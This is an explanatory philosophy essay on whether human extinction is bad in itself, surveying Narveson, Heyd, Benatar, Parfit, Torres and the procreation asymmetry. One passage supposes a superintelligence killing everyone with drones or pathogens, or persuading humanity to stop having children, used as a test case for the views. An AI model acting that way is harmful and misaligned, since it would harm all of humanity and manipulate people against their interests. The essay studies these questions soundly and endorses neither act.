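# Person-affecting and antinatalist views that human extinction is not bad in itself

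## What it means to say that extinction is not bad in itself

Most people who consider human extinction think it would be a disaster. David Heyd (2023), in *The End of Humanity*, describes this as the traditional attitude of both philosophers and the public, who believe the world itself would lose much of its value, especially if the universe holds no other intelligent beings. Heyd, an emeritus professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, rejects that attitude, and so does the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson, who raised the question in the 1960s. The South African philosopher David Benatar goes further and thinks a world without people would be better than the present one.

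These philosophers deny that the absence of people would be bad in itself, but none of them is indifferent to mass death. To understand their claim, we need to separate the two, because the word "extinction" can refer to both.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Humanity could end in a catastrophe that kills everyone within a week. It could also end because everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last person dies about 120 years later. Both result in a world with no people. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) calls the process by which humanity ends "going extinct" and the state that follows "being extinct", and compares them to dying and being dead. A person might fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or might mind both.

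The claim that extinction is not bad in itself is about the state of being extinct rather than the process of going extinct. Someone who accepts it can still find a catastrophe that kills everyone as horrifying as anybody else does. A world in which people stop having children is a more revealing case, because nobody in it kills anyone. If it is still a tragedy, the tragedy must lie either in the absence of people afterwards or in some harm to the last people alive.

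Going extinct could harm the last people. Torres points out that in ordinary disasters people console one another with the thought that it is not the end of the world, which would be false comfort for a generation that knew it was the last. That kind of hopelessness is part of going extinct, whatever the cause. A voluntary end is therefore harmless only if one stipulates that it is, as philosophers who use the childless world as a test case usually do.

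Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds that philosophers use "humanity" sometimes to mean the members of the species and sometimes to mean what people can do, such as reasoning, making art and cooperating. In the second sense, humanity might end while human bodies went on living, or it might continue in beings of another kind. Narveson, Heyd and Benatar discuss the simpler case in which there are no more people.

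### Three positions

Almost everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. They disagree about what to add to this. Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the number of deaths. Nearly everyone draws the same rising line until the last person dies. At that point, some think the line levels off, others that it rises sharply, and others that it drops.

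Those who think it levels off hold what Torres calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only insofar as the process of going extinct is bad. "Extinction" then just means the upper limit of a casualty count or, in the childless world, the result of enough people making a choice that each is entitled to make. Torres, who leans towards this view, concludes that extinction poses no moral problem of its own, since we can already describe everything bad about it in terms of suffering and death.

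At the end of *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Narveson asks whether a universe containing people would be morally better than one containing none. He answers that it would not be, "as such", at least on utilitarian grounds (utilitarianism is the theory that acts are right or wrong according to their effects on happiness). Someone may well prefer the populated universe, but Narveson does not count that as a moral preference, because on his account every duty arises on behalf of some person whose happiness is affected.

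An equivalence view can also be about what is wrong rather than what is bad. Torres's example comes from contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. In an earlier paper, *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Finneron-Burns argued that nobody now alive could reasonably reject a principle allowing extinction that had no involuntary bad effects on them, in which case such an extinction would wrong no one.

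Further-loss views hold that the missing future is a loss of its own, on top of whatever going extinct involves. In the best-known illustration, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With a population of eight billion, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second would kill another 80 million, so an equivalence theorist who goes by the number of deaths will find the step from peace to the first war about a hundred times worse than the step from the first war to the second. For Parfit, the last 80 million deaths also prevent everything that the survivors and their descendants would have done and enjoyed. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl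 Sagan that this future could include 500 trillion people, far more than are alive today, if humanity lasts another ten million years at a steady population with lives of a hundred years.

This reasoning doesn't depend on violence, as the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick was probably the first to say outright. He saw nothing obviously wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but Torres reports that he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A further-loss theorist can therefore condemn a childless world even if it has no victims.

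The further loss could be of something other than happiness. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Parfit describes people who care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and who would mourn extinction because the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead. Other theorists, whose position *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* criticises, think humanity itself has value, beyond the welfare of future lives. So even if a defender of equivalence views proves that nobody loses happiness by never being born, they still have to explain why the absence of the arts and sciences would not be bad.

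The third group, whom Torres calls pro-extinctionists, think things would be better with no people. The leading contemporary example is Benatar, who argues from the premise that coming into existence is always a harm. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes his conclusion that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". Other pro-extinctionists start from the damage humans do to animals and ecosystems. A pro-extinctionist can think an empty world better without thinking it good. Torres mentions Simon Knutsson, who regards an empty world as the best possible one but declines to call it good, whereas Benatar does seem to think it positively good.

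Heyd fits this scheme less neatly. He claims that nothing can have value without valuers, beings for whom things can be good or bad, so once humanity is gone it no longer makes sense to ask what the world is worth. While Narveson denies that a universe with people is better than one without, Heyd rejects the question. In practice this puts him close to the equivalence theorists, since on his account being extinct is not bad. But it is not good either, so he cannot follow Benatar in welcoming an empty world.

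### Worse for whom?

The disagreement about extinction rests on a more general one about what can make any outcome worse than another. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, while on an impersonal view it can be better or worse without being so for anyone. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit gave as examples the impersonal principle that we ought to increase happiness and the person-affecting principle that it is better to do what affects people for the better.

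Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, considers a third child whom she could have had but did not. Suppose the child would have been happy and nobody else would have been worse off. On a person-affecting view, the world without the child is no worse, because it is not worse for anyone in it. Someone with an impersonal view can call it worse simply because it contains one fewer happy life.

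Roberts then extends the case to the whole species. In two possible futures, everyone now alive has the same level of wellbeing, say 10. In one, many later people also live at level 10, and in the other, nobody lives after them. Some people rank the future with later people higher, and a few rank it lower. Roberts ranks it neither higher nor lower, provided no other available outcome would have been even better for the later people.

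Person-affecting views differ over whose interests count. Heyd counts only the interests of actual people. Roberts holds that people who never exist also matter for their own sakes, but that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists in that outcome. On both views, after the last death in the childless world, there is no one whose loss could count against it.

Much therefore depends on which people are actual. Possible people, as the term is used here, are people whose existence depends on the choice being judged. Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, calls them "potential" people and distinguishes them from future people who will exist whatever the chooser does. A couple deciding whether to have another child are deciding about a possible person. If they are deciding whether to leave a house built with asbestos, for the sake of children who will be born in any case, they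 are deciding about future people, and Heyd gives those children full standing even though nobody yet knows who they will be. Whether someone counts as possible or future also depends on who is choosing. A neighbour's future child is a possible person for the neighbour but a future person for everybody who has no say in the matter. When all of humanity decides together to have no children, everyone who might have come later is a possible person, and on Heyd's view none of them has a claim to be born.

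The procreation asymmetry, which recurs throughout the debate, is the claim that a life's expected misery is a reason not to create it, while its expected happiness is no reason to create it. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends it as an intuition about moral reasons. Mogensen states it in terms of outcomes, saying that, other things being equal, adding a life not worth living makes things worse, while adding a life worth living makes them neither better nor worse. Narveson gives the example of a couple who know that any child of theirs would have a painful hereditary disease all its life. He thinks that they have a duty not to have the child, but that a couple who could expect a happy child have no duty to have one.

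Heyd holds a person-affecting view but does not accept the asymmetry. He thinks that a possible child's prospects, whether happy or miserable, give no reason for the child's sake either to create it or not to, and that any objection to creating it must come from the interests of actual people. He and Narveson still agree about the childless world, because that agreement requires only the half of the asymmetry that concerns happy lives.

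### What the views do not permit

All three philosophers still consider killing everyone terrible. The people who would die are actual people, so they have full moral standing on Heyd's view, and Narveson's duties not to inflict misery and to relieve it apply to them as to anyone. Benatar accepts extinction only if it results from people ceasing to have children. Some pro-extinctionists do favour murder, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for releasing engineered pathogens to wipe out the species, but Torres treats it as a fringe exception. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which also wants humanity to disappear, rejects any method that causes suffering or shortens lives.

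Torres applies the point to a superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than any human. If it killed everyone with drones or pathogens, all three camps would condemn the killing, though pro-extinctionists would think the resulting world without humans an improvement. If it used honest arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection, most pro-extinctionists would be pleased, and further-loss theorists would still see an enormous tragedy.

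A harder case is killing everyone so suddenly and painlessly that nobody notices. This causes no suffering, so how bad an equivalence theorist judges it to be may depend on the old dispute over whether death harms the person who dies. Followers of Epicurus hold that it does not, since there is no longer anyone to harm. An equivalence theorist who rejects that doctrine can call the painless killing very bad, because it deprives billions of living people of the rest of their lives.

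A person-affecting view does not imply that people should stop having children. Narveson allowed in 1967 that there could even be a duty to have them if the existing population would suffer from a lack of new members, though he thought such situations were extremely rare. Many years later, looking back on his papers about population, he wrote that people should generally have as many children as they want and can handle, or none if they prefer.

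## Arguments from what harm, benefit and value mean: Narveson and Heyd

Narveson wrote his 1967 paper to answer a stock objection to utilitarianism, and he mentioned extinction only in the last paragraph. According to the objection, a utilitarian must want people to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson thinks this misreads the theory. Utilitarians want everyone to be as happy as possible, which means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. This does not require anyone to bring more people into existence.

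Narveson starts from the premise that every duty arises on behalf of someone whose happiness is affected. He then asks whose happiness increases when a couple have a happy child. The parents may be delighted, and the child may grow up to do a lot of good, but he sets these indirect effects aside because the objection is about the child's own happiness. The rest of the population is as happy as before. The child is happy, but not happier than before, since there was no earlier state in which it was less happy. Because the birth has made nobody happier, he concludes that the child's happiness gives nobody a duty to have the child.

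Narveson argues that a new person can raise average happiness without anyone benefiting. Suppose that 99 people each have a happiness of 1, and a couple among them have a child with a happiness of 2. The total rises from 99 to 101 and the average from 1 to 1.01. He compares this to the king of an imaginary country, Fervia, announcing that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase because a city of extremely happy Martians will join the kingdom. The average will rise, but the king has misled his subjects, who took him to mean that their own lives would improve. "Fervians" refers to a larger group after the Martians join, and no individual Fervian gains anything. Likewise, each of the 99 people still has a happiness of 1, and the child's happiness has not risen from a lower level.

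The example works against anyone who infers from a higher average that people's lives have improved. It is weaker against J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian whom Narveson quotes, who preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings. Smart thought the larger universe was better, but did not infer that anyone's life had improved. Narveson calls Smart's preference a matter of taste, and says that a duty to create people so that we can make them happy would be like a duty to make as many promises as possible so that we can keep them. But few people think kept promises are worth having for their own sake, whereas Smart thinks happiness is, so the comparison assumes what he denies.

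So far the argument seems to prove too much, because if a happy child is no better off for being born, a miserable child is no worse off. Narveson accepts this, and therefore derives the duty not to have a miserable child from the logical form of duties in general. The duty to relieve suffering is a rule that if any person is suffering, one must relieve that suffering. One can break it only if somebody exists whose suffering one has failed to relieve, so one complies with it if nobody is suffering. A couple who have a child in unavoidable pain will break the rule, which they could have avoided by not having the child. A couple who decide against having a happy child break no rule, because there is no child whom they are failing to make happy.

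The result depends on which duties we start with. Narveson notices that a duty to make everyone as happy as possible would forbid having any child who will foreseeably fall short of that, which means nearly every child. He concludes that utilitarians have no such duty, although he began by summarising utilitarianism in almost those words. The logical form explains how a duty could forbid creating people without ever requiring it, but not why suffering should give rise to a duty when imperfect happiness does not. A more demanding list of duties would lead towards antinatalism, the view that it is always or almost always wrong to bring people into existence.

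Narveson denies that a universe with people is morally better than one without them, which follows from this account of duty. Duties towards people arise only where there are people, so no duty goes unfulfilled in a universe without them, and nobody has a duty to create new duties.

### Can existence be good for someone?

Even if being born does not make a child happier, it might still benefit the child. Parfit pointed out that Narveson had combined two problems when he asked with whom, or with what, we are comparing the newborn. If the problem is that we cannot compare life with non-existence, then we don't benefit people by saving their lives either, since they would not exist without the rescue. If the problem is that we have nobody to refer to, it arises only when a couple do not conceive, because once there is a child, there is someone who may have benefited. The argument can therefore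 show at most that failing to conceive a child harms nobody.

McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, suggests that existence can be good or bad for a person without being better or worse for them than never existing, which would make it a non-comparative benefit or harm. Being "better off" requires two states of the same person, but something can be "good for" a person without such a comparison. A life full of friendship and interesting work is good for the person living it, whatever we say about never having existed. Narveson (1978) had objected that this means giving the unconceived a score of zero, as if they were people who were neither happy nor unhappy. McMahan replies that the zero can stand for the absence of happiness or misery before the person existed, rather than for anyone's condition.

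Narveson and McMahan also disagreed about how large the benefit would be. Narveson followed the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who thought that conception deserves credit for only a fraction of a person's lifelong happiness, just as each vote deserves a hundredth of the credit when a candidate needs a hundred votes to win. McMahan points out that a candidate who is one vote short still loses. Likewise, none of the person's happiness would occur without conception, so he concludes that all of it counts as a benefit of conception.

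This doesn't make extinction bad, because in an empty world nobody goes without the benefit. McMahan distinguishes two readings of the person-affecting view. On the narrow reading, an act is worse for people only if there is or will be someone for whom it is worse. This supports the procreation asymmetry and implies that the absence of future people is not worse for anyone. On the broad reading, an act is worse for people whenever an alternative would have done people more good, including people who would exist only as a result of that alternative. An act can then be worse for people even if it isn't worse for anyone who ever exists. If existence is as large a benefit as McMahan thinks, the broad reading has the same implications as the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the most happiness overall, and an early extinction would be a vast loss.

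Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, defend something like the broad reading against Finneron-Burns's contractualism. They draw on Parfit's last paper, where he held that existence can be good for a person without being better for them, and that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another would have. When we decide whether a happy person will exist, we choose between an outcome that is good for that person and one that is not. Beard and Kaczmarek think we have a reason to bring about the first outcome because the person would be glad to be alive. This reason need not weigh as much as the claims of people who would otherwise be worse off. They use this to answer Finneron-Burns's worry that, if possible people had claims, almost anything we do would wrong someone.

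A defender of the narrow reading will answer that possible people have this claim only in the outcome that satisfies it, so if we choose the other outcome, nobody has an unmet claim. Ordinary claims do differ in this way, but anyone who accepts the procreation asymmetry already gives weight to the prospects of possible people when those prospects are miserable. A couple who decide against having a child who would be in constant pain seem to be acting for the sake of someone who will never exist. McMahan makes this point against Jonathan Bennett, who had defended the asymmetry partly by arguing that it makes no sense to count the happiness of people who never exist. Narveson can still argue from the form of duties, since a duty would be broken only if the miserable child existed. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that nothing they say could force a contractualist to change position.

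### Making people happy and making happy people

Narveson's best-known sentence comes from his second paper on the subject, *Moral Problems of Population* (1973): "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Pummer 2016, *Adding Happy People*). Drawing on this sentence, philosophers use "neutrality" to mean the claim that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome (2005) thinks this is our most common intuition about population.

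The 1973 paper gives a reason for neutrality that does not depend on the meaning of "happier". Narveson writes that we should promote people's happiness "because they are people and that is the way people should be treated", not because happiness is a nice thing for the universe to contain (quoted at length in Arrhenius and Bykvist, *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, 1995). He thinks that intrinsic value of that kind belongs to aesthetics. One person may like a world of rugged mountains with a small, hardy population, and another may prefer a world full of varied cities. The second world contains more happiness, but Narveson sees no moral ground for choosing between them. He finds repulsive the idea that America is a happier country than Canada because it has more people. This is a better answer to Smart than the comparison with promises, because it explains how someone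 can care about happiness without wanting as much of it as possible.

Arrhenius and Bykvist test the theory on Adam and Eve, who can either live alone or live equally well alongside a billion billion others. All but one of the others would be as happy as Adam and Eve, and that one would be slightly unhappy. The theory favours the outcome in which Adam and Eve live alone, because the one person's unhappiness counts against the larger population and the happiness of the rest does not count in its favour.

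The same reasoning threatens Narveson's view of extinction. Any real future will include some miserable lives. If their misery counts against that future and nobody's happiness counts for it, extinction seems to be an improvement, which is Benatar's conclusion rather than Narveson's. Beard and Kaczmarek raise a similar difficulty for Frick, who also defends neutrality. They argue that his view implies a new generation much like the present one would make the world worse, because a small number of bad lives would outweigh any number of good ones. To avoid this, a neutral theorist has to let the happiness of new people offset the misery of others without letting it count as a reason to create anyone.

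Narveson returned to the subject in *On the survival of mankind* (1983), for a collection on environmental philosophy, and at some point he gave up utilitarianism. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he looks back on his early papers and keeps what he calls his original "insight", that parents do not confer life on anyone, because before the child exists there is no one to confer it on. But he now applies it to misery as well as happiness. He says that expecting bad results for a child cannot rule out having it, and he judges the parents mainly by whether they can bear the costs themselves. He makes an exception for a baby who would soon die of a horrible disease.

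He also grants that the existence of people with good lives is normally a good thing and a reason to create them, which is more than neutrality allows. This makes less difference to extinction than one might expect, because his account of why the goodness of those lives should matter to us appeals to people who already exist. He says that parents and benevolent people simply like there to be happy people, and that additional people benefit those around them. Neither reason gives anyone grounds to regret an empty universe for the sake of the people who might have lived in it.

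### Heyd on value without valuers

Narveson argued about happiness and duty, whereas Heyd makes a claim about every kind of value. He introduces it with a dispute between Sidgwick and the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. Sidgwick thought that nothing is good apart from human existence, and Heyd agrees with him. Heyd holds that anything good must be good for a being with desires, needs, ideals or interests. A clean river can be good for the people who live beside it, but nothing can be good for the river itself, because it has none of these.

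Heyd claims only that value always attaches to someone. This does not make value a matter of opinion. Pain is bad for the person who has it whatever anyone believes, and things can be good for people who are unaware of them.

Heyd then argues that if things have value only for valuers, the existence of valuers makes value possible and so cannot itself be valuable. He compares human beings to the metre rod in Paris, the bar that once defined the length of a metre. We can use the rod to measure everything else, but we learn nothing by measuring it against itself. He concludes that the existence of people does not make the universe better than an empty one.

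Heyd accepts that people value the survival of humanity, and thinks that this is the only kind of reason there can be for continuing the species. People want children, they hope that others will finish what they have begun, and each generation depends for many years on the next, all of which are interests of actual people. It is awkward for Heyd's view that *Genethics* allows animals to be valuers. If other sentient creatures outlived us, some things would still be good or bad for them, so his claim that nothing would have value fits a universe without sentient life better than an Earth without humans.

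Heyd concludes that the good of the people we might create has no ethical bearing on whether to create them, how many to create or what they should be like. Only the interests, ideals and rights of actual people bear on these choices. He calls this position generocentrism, because in the simplest case the actual people are the "generators", such as the parents. His purest example is the creation story in Genesis. Before there were any people, creating them could not have been good for them, so it must have been good for God. Heyd therefore reads "be fruitful and multiply" as a blessing rather than a commandment.

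This is also why Heyd rejects the procreation asymmetry. Its defenders say that a miserable child can complain of having been born, while a child who would have been happy but is never born cannot complain. He replies that a happy child can be thankful for having been born, while nobody can be thankful for having been spared a miserable life.

Critics have looked for problems in how the view determines who counts as actual, since so much depends on it. *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* describes a circle. While I am undecided about having a child, the child is a possible person whose interests do not count, so I may decide to have it. Once I decide to, I must treat it as a future person, and if its life would be bad, I ought not to have it. If I then change my mind, the child becomes merely possible again, and I am free to have it. Heyd avoids the circle by denying that my decision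 makes the child actual for me. Because I can still change my mind, the child becomes actual for me only at some point between conception and birth.

One of Parfit's cases raises a problem for this reply. A woman who plans to conceive in a few months will have a child with a disability unless she takes a treatment now. The treatment would not affect which child she has, so if she refuses it, that same child will be worse off than it could have been. But because the child's existence still depends on her when she refuses, its interests appear not to count on Heyd's definition.

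### The non-identity problem

In a related case, the woman could avoid the disability only by having a different child. She has an illness that would disable any child she conceives now but that will pass in two months. If she waits, she will have a different child because a different egg and sperm will be involved. A child conceived now would have a life worth living and could not have been born without the disability. Conceiving now therefore does not make that child worse off, so under a person-affecting principle she does nothing wrong to it. Yet it seems that she should wait. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying what is wrong with a choice that creates a worse-off person when the better choice would have created someone else.

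Parfit extends the case to whole societies. Suppose a policy slightly raises the quality of life for three generations but makes it much lower in several later ones. The policy affects who marries whom and when they conceive, so the later people would not have existed under a better policy. Because the original policy benefits people now and is worse for nobody, a person-affecting principle recommends it.

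Heyd accepts the consequence for individual parents. In his example, a woman with rubella can conceive a deaf child now or a hearing child three months later. In his view, both children are merely potential and neither has any moral standing. He thinks we can keep many of our intuitions against conceiving the deaf child, but we must justify them by the interests and ideals of actual people, such as the parents.

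He resists the consequence for social policy. He argues that although our policies affect which people will live in the future, there will be people in any case, and whoever they are, they will need clean air, food and water. We can therefore have duties to them as human beings without knowing or fixing their identities. Parfit had already called a similar move a cheat, because it treats a group of different possible people as if they were one actual person. Even if the move works, it does not apply to the childless world, where people are deciding whether later generations will exist at all.

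The strict person-affecting view is false if the woman should wait for the child's sake or because the outcome would be better, and not merely for her own sake or her family's. In that case, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, but this alone doesn't show that extinction is bad. In 1978 Narveson added a rule that parents who can choose which child to produce should produce the happier one, other things being equal. Under this rule, the woman is wrong to refuse to wait, but she may choose to have no child at all, and so may everyone else. McMahan objects that Narveson cannot derive the rule from his own theory, since no one is worse off when parents break it. A defender of neutrality who wants to keep the rule needs a separate argument for it.

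Heyd thinks there is no direct refutation of the impersonal view, and asks readers to compare the two positions with all their implications. The non-identity problem counts heavily against his. Someone who is certain that the woman with rubella morally ought to wait to conceive, even if she would rather not, has good grounds for rejecting his position.

### Meaning without successors

People may also have a stake in humanity's survival for their own sakes. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler worries that our lives would lose much of their meaning if nobody came after us. For example, a scientist working on a cure that would take fifty years to develop might see little point in continuing.

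In *The End of Humanity*, Heyd answers that the meaning of our lives does not depend on people existing beyond the next few generations, so humanity's extinction in a million years would not undermine it. This is plausible, since few people's projects reach that far. But this answer does not cover the last generation of the childless world, who have no one to teach or to leave their work to. If their lives lose meaning, that is a loss to actual people, and a person-affecting view can count it in full among the harms of extinction. On Heyd's own principles, it would also be a strong reason for people to go on having children.

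## Benatar's case that extinction would be better, and the evidence on how good lives are

Narveson and Heyd deny that a world without people would be worse than a populated one. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that a world without people would be better, because coming into existence always seriously harms the person who is created. His first argument compares existing with never existing and, if it works, holds however pleasant a life is. His second is that human lives are much worse than the people living them believe. The first argument can show only that existence is a harm, so he relies on the second to show that the harm is large.

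### The basic asymmetry

The first argument rests on four propositions, which Benatar calls the basic asymmetry:

1. Pain is bad when it is present.
2. Pleasure is good when it is present.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody enjoys that good.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad, unless it deprives somebody.

He arranges them in a table that compares a person's existing with the same person's never existing.

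| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present (bad) | Absent (good) |
| Pleasure | Present (good) | Absent (not bad) |

Benatar reads the table one row at a time. In the first row, never existing has an advantage, because no pain is better than pain. In the second row, he labels the presence of pleasure "good" and its absence "not bad", and he explains in *Every Conceivable Harm*, his 2012 reply to a group of critics, that by "not bad" he means "not worse". The pleasure is good for the person who has it, but if that person had never existed, nobody would have missed it. He concludes that existing is a net harm, because never existing is better in one row and worse in neither.

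The amount of pleasure makes no difference to this result. The critic David Boonin imagines a Lucky Child whose life will contain a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain, and Benatar replies that coming into existence harms even this child. He thinks the same of a blissful life with a single pinprick, although the harm would be tiny. In his view, coming into existence would not harm someone whose life had no pain, but that life would be no better than never existing.

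Benatar illustrates the second row with two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy lacks the capacity for quick recovery but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, but it doesn't make Sick better off than Healthy, who doesn't need it. Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is good only as a means, whereas pleasure is good in itself. Benatar answers that pleasure is good in itself for beings who exist, but that this doesn't make it good that such beings exist. He imagines creatures called "shmersons", who would greatly enjoy putting their fingers in their ears, and thinks it would be bizarre to call the world worse for lacking them. He may be right about that, but the comparison with Sick has another weakness, because a quick recovery can at best undo an illness, while the pleasures of a good life can more than make up for its pains.

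Another difficulty is that the third proposition calls the absence of pain good even when nobody exists for whom it could be good. Elizabeth Harman, whose objection appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, thinks it can only be good impersonally, while Benatar needs it to be good for a person. Benatar replies that we can judge it by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed, and who would have been better off without the pain. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure, so we need a reason to count only the interest in avoiding pain.

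### The judgements that the asymmetry explains

Benatar defends the basic asymmetry by arguing that it best explains four judgements that most people already accept. The first is the procreation asymmetry, which he states in terms of duties: we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. The second is that it would be strange to have a child for that child's benefit, but not strange to decide against having one because it would suffer. The third is that parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had it, but nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that they never had it. The fourth is that we are sad about people suffering in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

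In each case, the absence of suffering counts as good, which gives us a reason to avoid creating suffering, but the absence of happiness does not count as bad. Not everyone accepts these judgements. David Spurrett points to religious believers and nationalists who think there is a duty to have children. Benatar rightly answers that they want children for the sake of God or the nation, not for the children's sake. But Heyd rejects the procreation asymmetry, and anyone who thinks extinction would be a tragedy because of the happy lives it prevents already regrets an absence of happy people very like that on the empty island.

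Thaddeus Metz accepts the first judgement but explains it by the principle that we may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar objects that this just restates the judgement. Metz also proposes a rival table in which absent pain is "not bad" and absent pleasure is "not good", partly because symmetrical principles are preferable, other things being equal. This table avoids Benatar's conclusion, but it is hard to see how matching entries for pain and pleasure could explain why we treat them differently.

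Rivka Weinberg offers a more promising explanation of the procreation asymmetry, which is that only people who exist at some time have interests. If we create an unhappy person, we set back someone's interests, but if we fail to create a happy person, there is nobody whose interests we have set back. Benatar replies that she applies this fact selectively, because she considers only what happens when people break the supposed duties, and we could just as well consider what happens when they keep them. A couple who keep a duty to create a happy child create someone who benefits, whereas if they keep a duty not to create a miserable child, nobody ever exists who benefits. Looked at this way, the fact that interests depend on existence would support a duty to create happy people and no duty to avoid creating miserable ones. Weinberg therefore needs a further reason to focus on broken duties,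 as does Narveson, who also explains the asymmetry by asking whom we would fail if we broke a duty.

A natural answer is that to act wrongly is to break a duty, so a victim matters in a way that a missing beneficiary does not. Benatar would ask why, but when it comes to why absent pain should count and absent pleasure should not, he says only that this strikes him as a fundamental moral truth. Both explanations therefore rest on an unexplained asymmetry. His has the advantage of covering all four judgements, since an account of duties does not explain the judgements about regret and sadness. This gives the basic asymmetry some support, but none of the four judgements implies that a happy life harms the person who lives it.

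### Whether existence is therefore a harm

Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts all four propositions but denies that they lead to Benatar's conclusion. Draper imagines one outcome in which Jane Doe has an exceptionally good life, with some pain and even misery that her pleasures far outweigh, and another in which Jane never exists. Draper traces the basic asymmetry to a deeper one, which is that pain is bad unconditionally but a person's pleasure has value only if that person exists at some time.

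If so, the standards for comparing the outcomes depend on which outcome is actual. If Jane exists, her pleasure has value and far outweighs her pain, so her existing is better than her never existing. If she never exists, the pleasure she would have had has no value, but the pain would still have been bad, so her never existing is better.

Benatar's conclusion would follow if we used only the standards that apply in both cases, because the only one they share is that pain is bad. Draper thinks we should instead apply each case's full set of standards and rank the outcomes only if both sets give the same ranking. For Jane they don't, so Draper calls the outcomes incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If Jane's life would be miserable, never existing is better by both sets, because even when her pleasure has value, it does not make up for her pain. Draper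 can therefore keep the procreation asymmetry without accepting that good lives are harms.

This may seem to contradict her concession that never existing is better in one respect and worse in none. On her account, Jane's pain gives us a reason to prefer that Jane never exist, but Jane's pleasure cancels that reason without giving us a reason to create her.

Draper prefers her rule because Benatar's conflicts with the common-sense judgement that a person whose life contains far more good than bad would not have been better off never existing. Benatar rejects that judgement, and he thinks that people resist his conclusions because biases make them overrate their lives. But such a bias could not explain this judgement, which is about a life whose good things really do outweigh the bad ones. Benatar also cannot easily dismiss the judgement, because he relies on other common judgements to establish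 the asymmetry.

If Draper is right and future lives would be like Jane's, the basic asymmetry does not make an empty world better. Mogensen similarly argues that the procreation asymmetry does not favour extinction. Benatar could still reach his conclusion if most lives were more like the miserable one. Draper doubts that they are, but she admits she is an optimist by nature and worries that Benatar may be right about people like her.

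### How good lives are

Most people say their lives are going well, but Benatar argues that we should not believe them, citing three psychological findings. First, people remember pleasant experiences more readily than unpleasant ones, expect the future to go better than it will, and tend to think they are better off than most others, which cannot be true of most people. Second, people adapt to misfortune. Their satisfaction drops and then returns close to its old level, even if their circumstances have not improved. Third, people judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they tend to overlook hardships that everyone shares, such as growing old.

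Of these findings, only optimism consistently makes people rate their lives too highly. People also get used to good fortune, and comparing themselves with richer neighbours can make their lives seem worse than they are. Benatar grants this, but believes that adaptation and comparison never fully cancel the optimism and often reinforce it.

Brooke Alan Trisel objects that much of the research used American students, and that some studies did not find the same optimism in Japan. Benatar answers that the psychologists Margaret Matlin and David Stang reviewed studies of many other groups, including children and mill workers, and found only one exception to the tendency to see most experiences as pleasant. He adds that the studies with Japanese participants tested only what people expected of the future. These replies are fair and make it likely that optimism is widespread, but they do not show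 how large an error it causes.

In the World Happiness Report for 2025, people rated their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. National averages ranged from about 1.4 in Afghanistan to about 7.7 in Finland. This gap does not fit well with Benatar's claim, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, that poor people almost always rate their happiness as highly as rich people do. Adaptation has evidently not led Afghans to rate their lives highly.

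Saul Smilansky points out that people report more happiness in the societies where we would expect them to be happier. Benatar replies that this could still be true if people everywhere overrated their lives. If lives in two countries deserved scores of 2 and 5, and everybody added 2 points, a survey would find 4 and 7. The countries would be in the right order, but both scores would be too high. Surveys cannot rule this out. But some exaggeration is not enough for Benatar's argument, because someone who gives their life an 8 when it deserves a 6 may still have a good life. The survey scale also has no score that marks the point where a life's good outweighs its bad, so even perfectly accurate scores would not tell us how many lives are good overall.

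Self-reports are better evidence of how people feel than of how good their lives are. Benatar agrees with Smilansky that people cannot be wrong about whether they are currently in pain or feeling pleasure. He also accepts that an optimistic view of one's life makes it somewhat better, but not that it makes the life as good as it seems. Reports of satisfaction are therefore stronger evidence of a good life if being satisfied is a large part of living well, and weaker if a good life depends mainly on things people can be mistaken about, such as health and knowledge.

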